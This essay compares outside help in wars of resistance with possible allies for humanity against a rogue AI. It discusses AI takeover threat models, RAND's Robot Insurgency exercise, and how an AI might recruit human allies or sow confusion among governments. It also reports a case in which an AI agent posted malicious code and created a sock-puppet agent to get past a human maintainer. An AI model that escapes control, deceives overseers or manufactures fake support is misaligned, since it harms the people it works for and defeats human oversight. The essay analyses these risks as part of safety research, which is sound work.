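# Outside allies in wars of resistance, and whether AI systems could be humanity's ally against an AI takeover

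## Why a worldwide AI adversary might leave humanity without an outside ally

Peoples who drove out a stronger invader often had help from another power. France sent the American colonists money, troops and a fleet; the Soviet Union and China armed North Vietnam; Pakistan gave Afghan fighters a place to retreat to. The helper lay outside the invader's control and usually wanted the invader weakened for its own reasons. Researchers who study the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) take seriously a conflict in which the stronger side consists of AI systems that act through computer networks in every country at once. It is hard to say who could then help humanity from outside those systems' control.

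These researchers fear an AI takeover, in which AI systems gain decisive power over the world and humans cannot take it back. Paul Christiano, who helped invent the technique of training AI models on people's ratings of their answers, gave the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026. According to Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, he told the audience that the risk of a takeover within three years was high, "something like a coin flip" if development went on as fast as possible. Experts disagree widely about the odds, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), published in February, records. The report also includes the judgement that AI systems at the time showed only early signs of the abilities they would need. Policy writers more often use the phrase "loss of control", which covers milder cases too. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) compares published definitions of the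 phrase and shows that they differ over whether humans could ever regain control.

A misaligned AI is an AI system that pursues goals its makers and users did not intend and would reject. A rogue AI is a misaligned AI that also operates outside human control, so a misaligned system that still runs under supervision on its developer's servers is not yet rogue. An aligned AI reliably acts on human intentions or interests, even when it could get away with not doing so, so good behaviour under observation is not enough to show that a system is aligned. Because many AI systems with different aims may exist at once, writers also speak of an AI faction, a group of AI systems that share goals and act together, and whose goals differ from those of other such groups. An outside ally is a power, not necessarily a state or even human, that is outside the enemy's control and gives a resisting side arms,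 money, refuge or forces.

### What an outside ally supplies

In *Trends in Outside Support for Insurgent Movements*, written for the American research organisation RAND, Byman, Chalk and colleagues (2001) surveyed 74 post-Cold War insurgencies and judged that state support had played a major role in starting, sustaining or otherwise assisting 44 of them. Many of those rebels were fighting their own government rather than a foreign invader, but guerrillas need much the same things in either case. The survey's findings and the history of the American Revolution suggest that an outside ally can supply five things: arms and money, sanctuary, forces of its own, a threat elsewhere that ties the enemy down, and diplomatic standing. Each would look different in a struggle against an AI.

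The RAND study ranks money above weapons, because insurgents can often buy or steal the weapons they need. Iran's support for Hezbollah, which Byman and colleagues conservatively estimate at $100 million a year, paid for fighters and for the social services that won the group its following. In a war against an AI, cash might be of little use to people whose banks run on networks the AI can enter. The nearest equivalent to money would be computing power (the chips, data centres and electricity that AI models run on) and the models themselves. Stealing a model would be less useful than stealing a rifle, because the model might keep pursuing the goals it had before.

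Sanctuary is territory where fighters can rest, train and resupply and which the enemy cannot or will not attack. Byman and colleagues call it essential to any guerrilla movement. They attribute part of the African National Congress's success, compared with its rival the Pan-African Congress, to its bases in Mozambique. The rival had no refuge abroad and faced the South African security forces without respite. Borders would not protect people from an AI adversary that travels through cables, so they would need a network it cannot enter. That would require machines with no internet connection, radios and switches the adversary has not compromised, and power stations that depend on neither the internet nor compromised equipment. Without such a network, groups hiding in the mountains might survive for a long time, but they could hardly coordinate with each other.

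Borders have also protected insurgents because an army that crosses one risks war with the state on the other side. Some governments accept that risk, as Israel did when it struck Palestinian bases as far away as Tunisia, but many do not. It is unclear whether the risk would deter a rogue AI. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) argues that deterrence requires an adversary that perceives threats, weighs consequences and changes its behaviour to avoid punishment, and that an AI that can copy itself and secure its own computing power may not respond to sanctions, legal liability or even force. The argument is more convincing for sanctions and lawsuits than for force, because data centres can be attacked and an AI may depend on them to reach its goals.

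Direct military help is rare and usually has a great effect. Laurent Kabila was an obscure guerrilla leader until Rwanda and Uganda sent troops to fight beside him, after which he overthrew the government of Zaire. Extra infantry would do much less against software. Defenders would instead be short of the skill to notice an intrusion, find the flaw behind it and repair thousands of systems before the attacker moved on. Even if a state sent every soldier and human programmer it had, they would work too slowly. Only other AI systems could keep up, which is one reason to look beyond states for an ally.

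An ally can help from far away by forcing the enemy to divert its forces. After France went to war with Britain in 1778, and Spain and the Dutch Republic later joined in, Britain had to divert troops and ships to the Caribbean and Europe, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *How a Treaty With France Helped Secure American Independence*. The diversion worked because a British regiment could be in only one place at a time. An AI model can run as many copies as there are chips to run them, so a new front would not spread it thin as it did the British army. To tie such an enemy down, an ally would have to threaten its supply of chips and electricity, or the plants that produce them.

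Diplomatic standing includes recognition, a voice in international bodies, and the denial of both to the enemy. At the time of the RAND study, the Taliban held over 90 per cent of Afghanistan, but joint opposition from Russia, the United States, Iran and China kept it from being recognised as the country's government. A rogue AI would not have a seat at the United Nations, but at least early on it would need people and firms to rent it servers or do physical work. Governments could try to stop them from dealing with it. Of the five forms of help, states could best give this one without AI of their own, provided they agreed on who the enemy was.

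### The argument that no state would qualify

A useful ally must be willing to help, be outside the enemy's control, and have strength to spare. Willingness is the easiest of these conditions to meet. Byman and colleagues found that states back insurgents mainly for geopolitical advantage. Such motives come and go, but survival is a steadier one. In *The Problem*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's introduction to AI risk, Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) expect human extinction if anyone builds AI far beyond human ability with anything like present methods. If they are right, every government has a reason to resist.

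France was useful to the American colonies because, until it chose to enter the war, it could ship them gunpowder while its own ports and arsenals were at peace. A worldwide AI attack might leave no country in that position. Countries under attack would have to defend their own hospitals and power grids before sending anything abroad.

Potential allies might also be exposed to the same adversary because they depend on the same technology. The banks, armies and ministries of every large state run on connected computers, and much of the software is the same from one country to the next. A handful of manufacturers make the most advanced chips, and a few companies supply the AI models that governments and businesses use all over the world. If one widely used model had a hidden goal, it would have that goal wherever it was running. Distance kept potential allies safe in earlier wars, but it would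 offer less protection against an adversary that could reach them through shared software and networks. The states with the most computing power to offer are also among the most connected.

The argument holds almost by definition for a completed takeover. Christiano described a world in which even Donald Trump, if he wanted to stop the AI systems, would have no more success than a private person trying to stop the US military. States may still formally exist in that world, but none is strong enough to help a resistance. The argument is more open to dispute while a rogue AI is at large but has not yet won.

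### Objections

An early rogue AI might hold only part of the world. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a study of how to detect loss of control from public information, uses a three-step scale of severity. "Deviation" means harm that people can contain easily. "Bounded" loss of control means severe damage that is difficult but not impossible to contain, and "strict" loss of control is maximally severe and permanent. Only the strict case clearly rules out an outside ally. In a bounded case, some countries would still have working networks and could send computing power and experts to those that did not. The rogue AI would also have weaknesses at that stage. It would look more like a guerrilla band than an empire, because it would need money, servers and places to hide.

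This is the best of the objections, but it depends on governments being able to use the time they have. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, found an extensive literature on preventing AI systems from operating outside human control, but very little work on what to do once one does. The objection also assumes that loss of control begins with an event people can date. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) allows for loss of control without such an event, since AI systems might gradually gain economic, cultural and governmental influence, or people might deliberately release highly autonomous systems. A gradual process would not leave a free half of the world that could come to the aid of an occupied half.

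Another reply is that a state with separate computing could stay outside. China is the obvious candidate, since it has its own AI developers and a filtered national internet. But in *Paul Christiano*, an interview with Patel (2026), Christiano argued that American laboratories guard their work so poorly that China could steal the weights of a superintelligent model, the files of numbers that make up the trained system, while its makers were still developing it. If the stolen model were misaligned, both powers would then be running the same adversary. A smaller country could disconnect entirely and might well survive as a refuge, but it could offer little computing power beyond its food and shelter.

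The last objection is that people may never see a contest between humans and AI, because both could be on each side. European empires conquered much of the world with soldiers recruited locally, and an AI could do something similar. In his Toronto lectures, Christiano said that an AI working against a company or a government could "recruit human allies" or "play off humans with conflicting goals" (Gibbs, 2026, *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*). A ruler who wanted help against a rival might offer the AI servers and legal protection, and so become an outside ally of the AI instead of humanity.

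*'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) describes a small example. During a safety evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute, an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks by itself) built on Anthropic's model Claude posted malicious code on the software site GitHub to complete a challenge. When a human maintainer stood in its way, it created a second agent that posed as a user of the product and vouched for the request. This single case is far from a war and involved one maintainer rather than a government, but it shows an AI system manufacturing what looked like human support. The objection also offers some hope, since some AI systems might fight for humans if humans can fight for an AI.

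### RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise

RAND has tried to find out how governments would behave in the early phase by running a game. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a scenario called Robot Insurgency, held over two months from the spring of 2025. In each two-hour run, the players acted as the US National Security Council's Principals Committee, the cabinet-level officials who advise the president in a crisis, and a facilitator played the national security adviser. Across the four runs, current or former government officials filled 17 of the 50 seats, and analysts from RAND and elsewhere filled the rest.

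The scenario has two turns. In the first, a huge cyberattack has struck self-driving vehicles, drones, robots and the control systems of water and power plants. It has killed 26 people in Los Angeles. Other countries report similar attacks, and nobody knows who is responsible. In the second, a week later, the players learn that autonomous AI agents carried out the attack. The agents have spread through digital systems worldwide and begun to take over factories. They do not communicate, and their motives are unknown.

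The players' preferred response depended on whom they blamed. If China was behind the attack, they regarded it as an act of war and wanted to forestall a Chinese move elsewhere, for instance in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were behind it, the response might call for a broad coalition, preferably including China. If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted rapid cooperation with China to lock down networks and stop the spread. The players saw that they could not do all of this at once, because a country cannot easily mobilise against China while asking for its deep cooperation. They found some steps that made sense whoever was to blame, such as hardening critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that the attacker might have compromised.

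Smith and colleagues report that many players thought an effective response might be nearly impossible if a rogue AI had spread as far as the second turn supposed. In every run, players looked for ways to strike back but were unsure how. Their ideas ranged from cutting off a single infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which destroy electronics over a wide area. RAND has since examined such options in a separate paper. Participants in one run pointed out that the agents would probably have compromised much of the world's telecommunications, so governments might be unable to trust the lines they were using to arrange their joint defence. In all four runs, at least some players argued that defence against AI-enabled attacks would probably require AI as well.

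The players' pessimism deserves somewhat less weight because RAND wrote the worldwide spread into the scenario, so they had no chance to prevent it, and because they were judging the tools of 2025. Also, nobody played the Chinese government, which would have had its own suspicions about the United States. The disagreement over blame is a more reliable finding, because it came from the players' own reasoning and recurred with different groups.

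States can therefore blame each other for a common enemy's attack. If Washington had acted on the first theory in the first turn and mobilised in the western Pacific, it would have learned a week later that it needed help from the government it had just threatened, and Beijing would have had little reason to believe the new explanation. The players wanted a back channel to China on rogue AI set up before any crisis, but they also asked for means to deter China and other states from exploiting the chaos. An AI could cause such a mistake on purpose. In Gibbs's account, Christiano warned that it could create confusion about whether a problem came from AI, from a government abusing AI or from technology companies. So the resisting side might treat a capable state as the attacker even if the AI did not control it.

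### Three positions on a substitute

If states cannot serve as humanity's ally, the remaining candidates are AI systems, and opinions differ on whether any of them would. One view is that aligned AI could defend humanity because it would have the speed and skill that states lack. Another is that there would be several AI factions with conflicting goals, and humans could bargain with one against the others, much as the American colonists used the rivalry between France and Britain. The most pessimistic view is that no AI would side with humans, either because AI systems would rather make deals with each other or because an AI that won with human help would no longer need them.

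## What outside help did in past wars of resistance

The American Revolution, Vietnam and Afghanistan are the best-known wars in which a weaker side that had outside help defeated a stronger power. In each, a patron (the power giving support) helped a client (the weaker party receiving it) outlast a much richer enemy, though the clients also did a great deal for themselves. Military analysts have studied many more insurgencies (armed revolts against a government or an occupier) and still disagree about whether outside help decides the outcome.

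### The American Revolution

France had wanted to weaken Britain ever since it lost Canada in the Seven Years' War. According to the Jamestown-Yorktown Foundation's *How did the French Alliance help win American Independence?*, the French foreign ministry began planning another war almost immediately after the Treaty of Paris ended that one in 1763. It later sent agents to America to find out how serious the colonists were about resisting British taxes. When supporters of the Patriot cause asked for help in 1774, the foreign minister, the Comte de Vergennes, thought it was too soon. According to *Challenging Historical Clichés about the French Participation in the American Revolutionary War*, France had also watched helplessly while other powers partitioned Poland, and it risked a war in America partly to restore its credibility with the smaller states that depended on it.

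From 1776 France helped the American colonists in secret, because it needed time to build up its own forces. The playwright Pierre Beaumarchais ran a front company, funded by the French and Spanish crowns, that shipped them muskets, cannon and gunpowder. They needed the powder most urgently because they made very little themselves. About nine-tenths of their supply in the first two and a half years of the war came from abroad, either as powder or as the saltpetre for making it. French subsidies and loans also paid for things that Congress, which could not levy taxes, could not otherwise buy. France joined the war openly only after the Americans had shown that they might win. They forced a British army to surrender at Saratoga in October 1777, and France signed an alliance with them four months later.

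A French army under the Comte de Rochambeau landed in Rhode Island in 1780. The next summer it marched with George Washington's army to Virginia, where a British force under Lord Cornwallis held the port of Yorktown. A French fleet from the Caribbean brought about 3,000 more soldiers, drove off the British ships that came to relieve Cornwallis, and blocked Chesapeake Bay. He surrendered in October 1781, and the House of Commons then voted against continuing an offensive war in America. French soldiers made up almost half of the besieging army, and the Americans had no fleet able to block the bay. The historian David Curtis Skaggs considers the French government's decisions in the winter before Yorktown critical to the American victory. The Past's *How the Americans defeated the British in the Revolutionary War* notes that the wider war had overextended British forces by then.

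Without French help, the American revolutionaries seem more likely to have faced a longer war and a worse peace than a British reconquest. One contributor to Retro Report's *How the World Came to Fight in America's Revolution* has no doubt that America would not exist today without the French, but that may go too far. Without imported powder, the Continental Army might not have survived to fight at Saratoga, and without the French fleet, the Royal Navy would probably have carried Cornwallis's men to safety. But the British never held much more than the ports and the land around them. In the countryside, local militias kept loyalists down and elected assemblies raised men and food. Over the course of the war, the Americans supplied most of the soldiers, as well as the local governments and the victory that persuaded France to join, but they could not have built a navy to match Britain's.

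### Vietnam

North Vietnam received far more help. Connable and Libicki's *How Insurgencies End* (2010), a RAND study of 89 insurgencies, lists what the Soviet Union and China sent. Between 1965 and 1972 the Soviet Union delivered 340 aircraft, 165 radars and 90 batteries of surface-to-air missiles, and it later added 400 tanks. It also sent thousands of advisers and anti-aircraft specialists. China equipped the infantry, sending more than 1.9 million small arms, over 64,000 artillery and mortar pieces and 11.4 million sets of uniforms between 1964 and 1975.

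Soviet missiles and radars increased American losses over North Vietnam but did not stop the bombing. Chinese soldiers also served in the North, perhaps 150,000 to 170,000 at the peak in 1967. They manned anti-aircraft guns and repaired railways and roads after air raids, which freed North Vietnamese soldiers to fight in the South.

China may have helped North Vietnam most through the threat that it would intervene. When American troops in Korea advanced close to the Chinese border in 1950, a large Chinese army crossed it and drove them back. President Lyndon Johnson did not want to repeat that war, and he never sent an army into North Vietnam. The North was therefore safe from ground attack, though not from bombers, and could train soldiers and send them south year after year. From 1966 the Americans worked instead on the McNamara Line, a barrier of fortifications, sensors and aircraft meant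 to cut South Vietnam off from the North and from Laos. It largely failed (Reider 2014, *External Support to Insurgencies*), and they abandoned it in 1969.

By its last years, the Vietnam War had become partly a contest between the two sides' foreign suppliers. North Vietnam may have lost 100,000 soldiers in its Easter Offensive of 1972, and China increased its deliveries to replace the lost equipment. Meanwhile, American aid to South Vietnam was shrinking. By late 1974, a fifth of the South's air force could not fly for lack of fuel and spare parts, and commanders were rationing artillery to three rounds per gun. The North conquered the South a few months later.

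Connable and Libicki judge that without Soviet and Chinese aid North Vietnam could at best have kept up an insurgency, perhaps a low-level one. That is hard to dispute for the final conquest, which the North carried out with tanks and heavy artillery, but it explains less well why the Americans had left by then. In the Tet Offensive of 1968 the Vietcong, the communist guerrillas of the South, attacked all over the country and lost so heavily that their organisation probably never recovered. The attack nevertheless broke the will of the American government and public to go on. The guerrillas carried foreign rifles, but it was Vietnamese who fought and were willing to accept such losses. Hanoi later put its military dead in the whole war at 1.1 million. South Vietnam lost even though it had the richer patron, with more than 530,000 American troops in the country at the peak.

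### Afghanistan

The Soviet Union sent troops into Afghanistan in December 1979 to save a communist government, and it withdrew the last of them in February 1989. Pakistan gave the Afghan resistance, the mujahideen, a refuge and a supply line. About three million Afghans fled to Pakistan, so fighters could leave their families in the camps there, rest and find recruits. The United States and Saudi Arabia paid for most of the weapons, and Pakistan's military intelligence service distributed them to the parties it preferred. From 1986 they included shoulder-fired American Stinger missiles, which forced Soviet aircraft to fly higher. Aircraft from the Afghan side sometimes struck across the border, but the Soviet Union never invaded Pakistan, which had American backing.

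*Continuity and Change in Guerrilla War*, a comparison with Spain's resistance to Napoleon, lists foreign help as one of several causes of the invaders' trouble. In both wars, the help was more effective than the invaders had expected. Their soldiers also mistreated civilians, the occupation authorities never built local support, and neither invading government would acknowledge how many troops the war required.

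Without Pakistan the revolt would probably have continued, because it had begun before the invasion and drew on deserters and captured weapons from the Afghan army. But without a refuge or modern missiles, the fighters probably could not have inflicted enough losses to make Moscow end the war. After the Soviets left, the government in Kabul held out for three more years on Soviet money and arms. It fell in 1992, a few months after the supplies stopped.

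Byman and colleagues describe how the Taliban formed among Afghan refugees, many of them students at religious schools in Pakistan. After the United States and its Afghan allies defeated the Taliban's army in 2001, the survivors retreated to Pakistan. By 2006, according to Connable and Libicki, they had recovered enough to seize several districts in southern Afghanistan. Pakistan was officially an American ally and its army fought some of the insurgents, but media reports indicated that parts of the state were still giving the Taliban money and supplies. American drones struck targets in Pakistan's tribal areas, but a ground invasion of a nuclear-armed ally was not a realistic option.

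Connable and Libicki expected that without its refuge in Pakistan, the Taliban would lose its winter resting place, one of its main supply hubs, its best recruiting grounds and about half of its grassroots support, and would retreat to isolated bases inside Afghanistan. They also thought that sanctuary alone could not sustain the movement, which had income from drugs and a following among Pashtuns who felt shut out by the Afghan and Pakistani governments. Nobody could test the forecast, because the Taliban still had its refuge when it took Kabul in August 2021, as the last American troops were leaving.

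### What studies of many wars found

Three victories that are famous because the weaker side won cannot show that outside help was necessary. In *Beating Goliath* (2007), Jeffrey Record, a professor of strategy at the US Air War College, tried to establish a general rule by reviewing eleven insurgent wars from 1775 onwards. He concluded that external assistance correlates with insurgent success more consistently than any other explanation. He found few if any unassisted victories "except against the most decrepit regimes".

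Record was arguing against three earlier explanations of why great powers lose to weaker opponents, which a review in Small Wars Journal sets out. Andrew Mack attributed these defeats to unequal will, since usually only the weaker side is fighting for survival. Ivan Arreguín-Toft argued that strong powers lose when they choose the wrong strategy for their opponent. Gil Merom argued that democracies lose because they cannot bring themselves to be brutal enough. Record accepted that will and strategy matter and that outside help does not guarantee victory, but he thought earlier writers had paid too little attention to where the weaker side got its weapons.

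Byman and colleagues rated sanctuary, money, political support and direct military intervention as critical. They rated training and weapons as valuable, and foreign volunteers, intelligence, organisational advice and inspiration as minor. Most successful movements learn in time to train their own fighters and gather their own intelligence. The ranking would differ in some wars. Weapons were critical to the American colonists, for example, because they could neither make nor capture enough gunpowder. Byman and colleagues also mention an older study of 14 forms of assistance in 132 campaigns from insurgencies between 1945 and 1981. Propaganda, international recognition and financial aid were very strongly associated with success.

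Connable and Libicki's 89 cases include rebel defeats as well as victories, which makes them a better test than Record's eleven. In 46 of these wars, a neighbouring state willingly gave the rebels sanctuary. The rebels won 20 of those wars and lost 12, and the rest had a mixed result or were still going on when the study appeared. Rebels without any sanctuary won 3 wars and lost 13. Rebels who had sanctuary only because a neighbour was too weak to keep them out won 3 and lost 3. They often had little other help, so Connable and Libicki conclude that sanctuary raises the chance of victory only if the host offers it voluntarily.

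In their data, rebels with state support won about twice as often as they lost, but those whose support had been withdrawn lost four times as often as they won. By contrast, Christopher Lawrence reports in *Third-Party Insurgencies* that outside support was not a primary driver of success. Lawrence directs the Dupuy Institute, a research organisation that studies historical data on armed conflict. The institute's analysis covered 89 cases, 83 of which appear in the published counts. The table compares those counts with RAND's and leaves out wars that were still undecided.

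| Outside support for the rebels | Rebels won | Government won | Mixed or unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND: from a state, and it lasted | 19 | 3 | 5 |
| RAND: from a state, but it ended | 2 | 8 | 7 |
| RAND: from non-state groups only | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| RAND: none | 1 | 12 | 4 |
| Dupuy: considerable | 5 | 9 | 0 |
| Dupuy: some | 18 | 20 | 6 |
| Dupuy: rebels mainly on their own | 7 | 11 | 5 |

In the RAND counts, rebels with no outside support almost never won. They have one victory, though one passage of the study lists three. In the Dupuy counts, the amount of support seems to make no difference, and rebels with considerable support did slightly worse than those who fought mainly alone. Lawrence found no correlation in the full set, in the 62 cases that were clearly insurgencies, or in the 36 that pitted insurgents against an outside intervening force, which are the closest to a war of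 resistance.

Connable and Libicki also ran a regression on the 73 wars in their set that had ended, to estimate how much each factor mattered when the others stayed the same. They scored a government victory as 3, a mixed result as 2 and a rebel victory as 0. They scored outside support as 2 if a state backed the rebels to the end, 1 if no state ever did, and 0 if the state withdrew. Each one-point rise in support was associated with a drop of about 0.59 in the outcome score, so wars in which the state stayed scored about 1.2 points lower, in the rebels' favour, than wars in which it withdrew. Only state support and the rebels' use of terrorism were statistically significant at the usual 95 per cent level, though sanctuary came close.

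The scoring assumes that losing a patron is worse than never having had one, and Connable and Libicki call the results suggestive rather than definitive. They also used the model to forecast the 16 wars in their set that were still under way, including Afghanistan. It indicated government victories in 14 and a mixed result in the other 2.

A larger data set partly supports Record's view. In *Rage Against the Machines*, Lyall and Wilson (2009) collected 286 insurgencies from 1800 to 2005 in which the rebels fought as guerrillas and at least 1,000 people died in battle. The state was more likely to lose when the rebels had external support, when it was an occupier, and when its army was more heavily mechanised. Great powers defeated insurgents in nearly 81 per cent of cases before the First World War and in only 40 per cent afterwards. Lyall and Wilson attribute the change mainly to mechanised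 armies, whose soldiers no longer live off the land and so learn less about the people around them. If they are right, some of the victories that Record credits to foreign patrons were due as much to the way the stronger side fought.

### Why the studies disagree

Record chose wars in which the weaker side mostly won. If nearly every insurgency gets foreign help, nearly every victorious one will have had it too, so the pattern would not show that help contributed to victory. This problem is serious because three quarters of the insurgencies in the RAND study received support from a state or other outsiders. The RAND and Dupuy researchers avoided it by including defeats, but they chose different sets of conflicts. Connable and Libicki left out 51 conflicts that they thought would reveal little about how insurgencies end, many of them closer to coups or riots. Lawrence's full set includes peacekeeping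 operations and other interventions, but he found no correlation after removing them, so the choice of cases cannot fully explain why the two studies' findings differ.

The definition of support probably matters more. Lawrence grades support by its amount, while Connable and Libicki ask who gave it and whether it lasted. These measures can give very different results, as they do for UNITA, the Angolan movement led by Jonas Savimbi. At least a dozen governments gave UNITA money or arms at some point, including China, Egypt, South Africa and the United States, so it looks well supported if judged by its list of donors. But in Connable and Libicki's account, none of them ever fully committed, and most lost interest within a few months or years. UNITA's fighters often had barely enough to live on. Its rival, the MPLA, had steady Soviet backing and Cuban troops, and it took and kept the capital.

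Support need not come from abroad. *Victory Has a Thousand Fathers*, a RAND study of what were then the 30 most recently resolved insurgencies, found that the best single predictor of government success was the ability to cut off the rebels' recruits, materiel and money. Such tangible support includes local taxes and captured rifles, although the study is often cited to show the importance of foreign patrons.

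Researchers also disagree about what counts as winning. In 1958 the French army completed the Morice Line, an electrified fence with mines and sensors along Algeria's borders with Tunisia and Morocco. According to estimates that Reider cites, closing the borders cut infiltration by as much as 90 per cent. The rebel National Liberation Front (FLN) was losing the fighting, but Algeria became independent in 1962. Record treats the FLN as an insurgency that was beaten because it lost access to aid. Lyall and Wilson use it as an example of rebels who were militarily ineffective but won politically by influencing opinion in France. The same war can therefore be evidence for or against the importance of outside help, depending on whether the researcher judges the outcome by the fighting or by the settlement.

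The hardest problem is that patrons choose their clients. If they back movements that would have won anyway, help will appear to cause victories that it didn't. Vergennes's refusal in 1774 and the alliance after Saratoga are consistent with this. But Reider describes research by Idean Salehyan, Kristian Skrede Gleditsch and David Cunningham, who found that moderately strong rebels are more likely to receive support than very strong or very weak ones. Patrons who avoid hopeless causes make help look more effective than it is, but if they also avoid movements strong enough to win without them, they make it look less effective. Lawrence points out that some patrons may only want to disrupt an opponent or force concessions from it, so a client's defeat does not always mean that the support failed.

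The effect of losing a patron is easier to judge when the patron leaves for reasons unrelated to the war. Greek communists fought their government from 1945 with sanctuary and supplies from Yugoslavia. In July 1949 Marshal Tito closed the border because the Greek party had taken Moscow's side in his quarrel with the Soviet Union, and the rebellion collapsed within months. Tito's motive lay outside the Greek war, so he was not simply deserting a losing side. But the collapse may also have had other causes. The rebels had switched to conventional battles that they could not win, and the Greek army, by then about ten times their size, had a capable new commander. Connable and Libicki consider the loss of Yugoslav support essential to the collapse, and the timing supports their view.

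Outside help probably raises a resisting side's chances, most clearly when it lasts. Lyall and Wilson found this association in a much larger set of wars than Lawrence's, and the Greek case suggests that the link is partly causal. Lawrence's result is a reason not to treat help as decisive, but only 14 of his cases had considerable support. If rebels had won three more of those, their record would have been favourable, at eight victories and six defeats.

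### Victories with little outside help

Record's rule would be wrong if weak sides had often won alone. Chalmers Johnson argued in a 1962 article, summarised by Reider, that guerrillas in China and Cuba had won without depending on secure refuges abroad, and that the loyalty of civilians decided such wars. Cuba is the clearer example, but it fits Record's exception for decrepit regimes. Fidel Castro began with about a dozen men in the mountains and defeated Fulgencio Batista's army in about two years. Batista's government was so corrupt that officers were defecting by 1958, and the United States had stopped sending him arms. Connable and Libicki name Cuba among the cases in which the loss of outside support crippled a government. Castro was also fighting a local dictator rather than an invader.

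At Adwa in March 1896, the Ethiopian emperor Menelik II destroyed an invading Italian army without the help of foreign troops. He had spent years buying modern rifles from European suppliers, including Italy, which had hoped to make him a client ruler. He also had the larger army, perhaps 100,000 men against fewer than 20,000. Because Ethiopia was an organised state with access to the world arms market, its victory would not appear in a data set of insurgencies.

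Haiti comes closest to a victory without a patron. Enslaved people rose against the French colony's planters in 1791, and their successors defeated an army that Napoleon sent in 1802 to restore French control. Yellow fever killed a large part of that army. But outsiders were involved throughout. Spain armed some of the rebels in the early years, and American merchants sold the rebels supplies. When Britain and France went back to war in 1803, the Royal Navy cut off the French reinforcements. This blockade did much of what an ally's fleet would have done, although Britain was not fighting for Haiti and had tried to conquer it a few years earlier.

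A committed patron is therefore not strictly necessary, but in each of these wars something else weakened the stronger side or armed the weaker one: a collapsing regime in Cuba, imported rifles in Ethiopia, disease and a rival navy in Haiti. Isolated movements without such an advantage usually failed. Reider lists the Huk rebels in the Philippines, the communists in Malaya and the Mau Mau in Kenya, who all fought in the 1940s and 1950s with little or no material help from abroad and lost.

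### What carries over to an AI adversary

These numbers cannot be applied to a war against AI. Connable and Libicki warn against using averages from past wars to predict any single one, even between human armies, and no data set includes a war against software. The reasons behind the numbers are more useful. A human resistance that depended on an ally for computing power or network defence could not quickly replace them if the ally stopped helping, which would leave it in South Vietnam's position. France waited for the American victory at Saratoga before forming an alliance, and a patron might likewise hesitate to commit resources to people who had already lost control of their infrastructure. Humans would therefore do better to recruit an ally early, while they still had something to offer and some prospect of winning.

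People resisting a rogue AI would lack some of the luck that helped weaker sides in the past. Yellow fever, for example, would not damage a data centre, although a software fault or a power failure might do similar harm to an AI. A rogue AI could also be as badly run as Batista's army, but nobody should rely on that when planning a resistance.

The greatest difference is in how the wars ended. Britain gave up America, France gave up Algeria, the United States left Vietnam, and the Soviet Union and later the United States left Afghanistan. Each could have fought on, but each could also go home to a country the war did not threaten. Their opponents had to make staying worse for them than leaving. Mack made this point about unequal will, and it helps explain why Lyall and Wilson found that occupiers are more likely to lose. In these wars, the outside ally mainly kept the resistance going until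 the stronger side was no longer willing to fight.

An AI with worldwide reach might have nowhere to withdraw to, and it would answer to no voters who could tire of the war. If it needed the same land, electricity and factories as people do, its stake could be as high as theirs. It might conceivably leave people alone if controlling them took more resources than they were worth to it, but a patron could do little to force it to. Such an AI would resemble a government fighting on its own soil more than a colonial army. Connable and Libicki found that insurgencies against such governments last about ten years at the median and that time tends to favour the government slightly, contrary to the common belief that insurgents win by surviving. Humans who merely held out might therefore gain nothing. They would have to disable the AI or take back the machines it runs on, and for that they would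 need an ally strong enough to help them win outright, as the French fleet helped the Americans do at Yorktown.

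## The case for aligned AI as humanity's defender

The most hopeful answer to the lack of an outside ally is that people could build one. On this view, most capable AI systems will be aligned, because companies and governments want systems that do as they are told. A rogue AI would start out in a small minority. Aligned systems would run on most of the world's chips with the owners' consent. They could earn money openly, hire people, and ask courts and police for help. A rogue AI would have to steal computing power or rent it under a false name, and each theft or false name would give aligned systems a chance to detect it. They could then trace it, repair the flaws it was using, and have its servers switched off.

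An aligned AI defender would run on the same networks as the rogue AI, whereas France and Pakistan were out of the enemy's reach. It would have to win by being stronger, much as the loyal part of an army puts down a mutiny.

### From "many AIs" to an AI Leviathan

OpenAI's founders made an early version of this argument when they announced the laboratory, then a non-profit, in December 2015. MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) quotes their statement that AI should be "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely". The journalist Steven Levy asked whether giving their work away would empower a "Dr. Evil". Sam Altman, who chaired OpenAI with Elon Musk, answered that most humans are good and together contain the bad ones, and he likewise expected that "many, many AIs, will work to stop the occasional bad actors". He was more afraid of a single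 AI far stronger than any other, because nothing could counteract it if it went wrong.

In *Should AI Be Open?*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2015) reprinted this exchange a few days later and attacked it. He described a race between a Dr Good, who tests an AI until she is sure it is safe, and a Dr Amoral, who does not. If Dr Good publishes what she learns, Dr Amoral can use it at once and will finish first. Alexander accepted that many AIs might keep each other in check if progress was slow and the systems were easy to control, but he expected neither. If an AI could go from the intelligence of a cow to far beyond human ability in a month, there would be no period when everyone had a useful AI of their own.

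Several companies have since stayed within months of each other, which fits the founders' picture better than Alexander's. But OpenAI now sells access to its strongest models instead of giving them away. Musk left in 2018 and later founded a competitor.

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, hoped that AI systems might supervise and even rewrite one another, without assuming that any single one would be safe. *High-level hopes for AI alignment*, a post on his blog Cold Takes, compares humanity to an eight-year-old who has inherited a trillion-dollar company and must hire an adult to run it. The child cannot judge the candidates but can have them criticise each other and then check a few simple facts. Karnofsky also hoped for "limited" AI, such as systems with no long-term aims or no understanding of human psychology, which might still be able to patch the security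 holes that a dangerous AI would exploit. He expected unlimited systems to become more powerful eventually, so the limited ones would have to do this work first. In 2025 he joined Anthropic, one of the companies that would have to build such systems.

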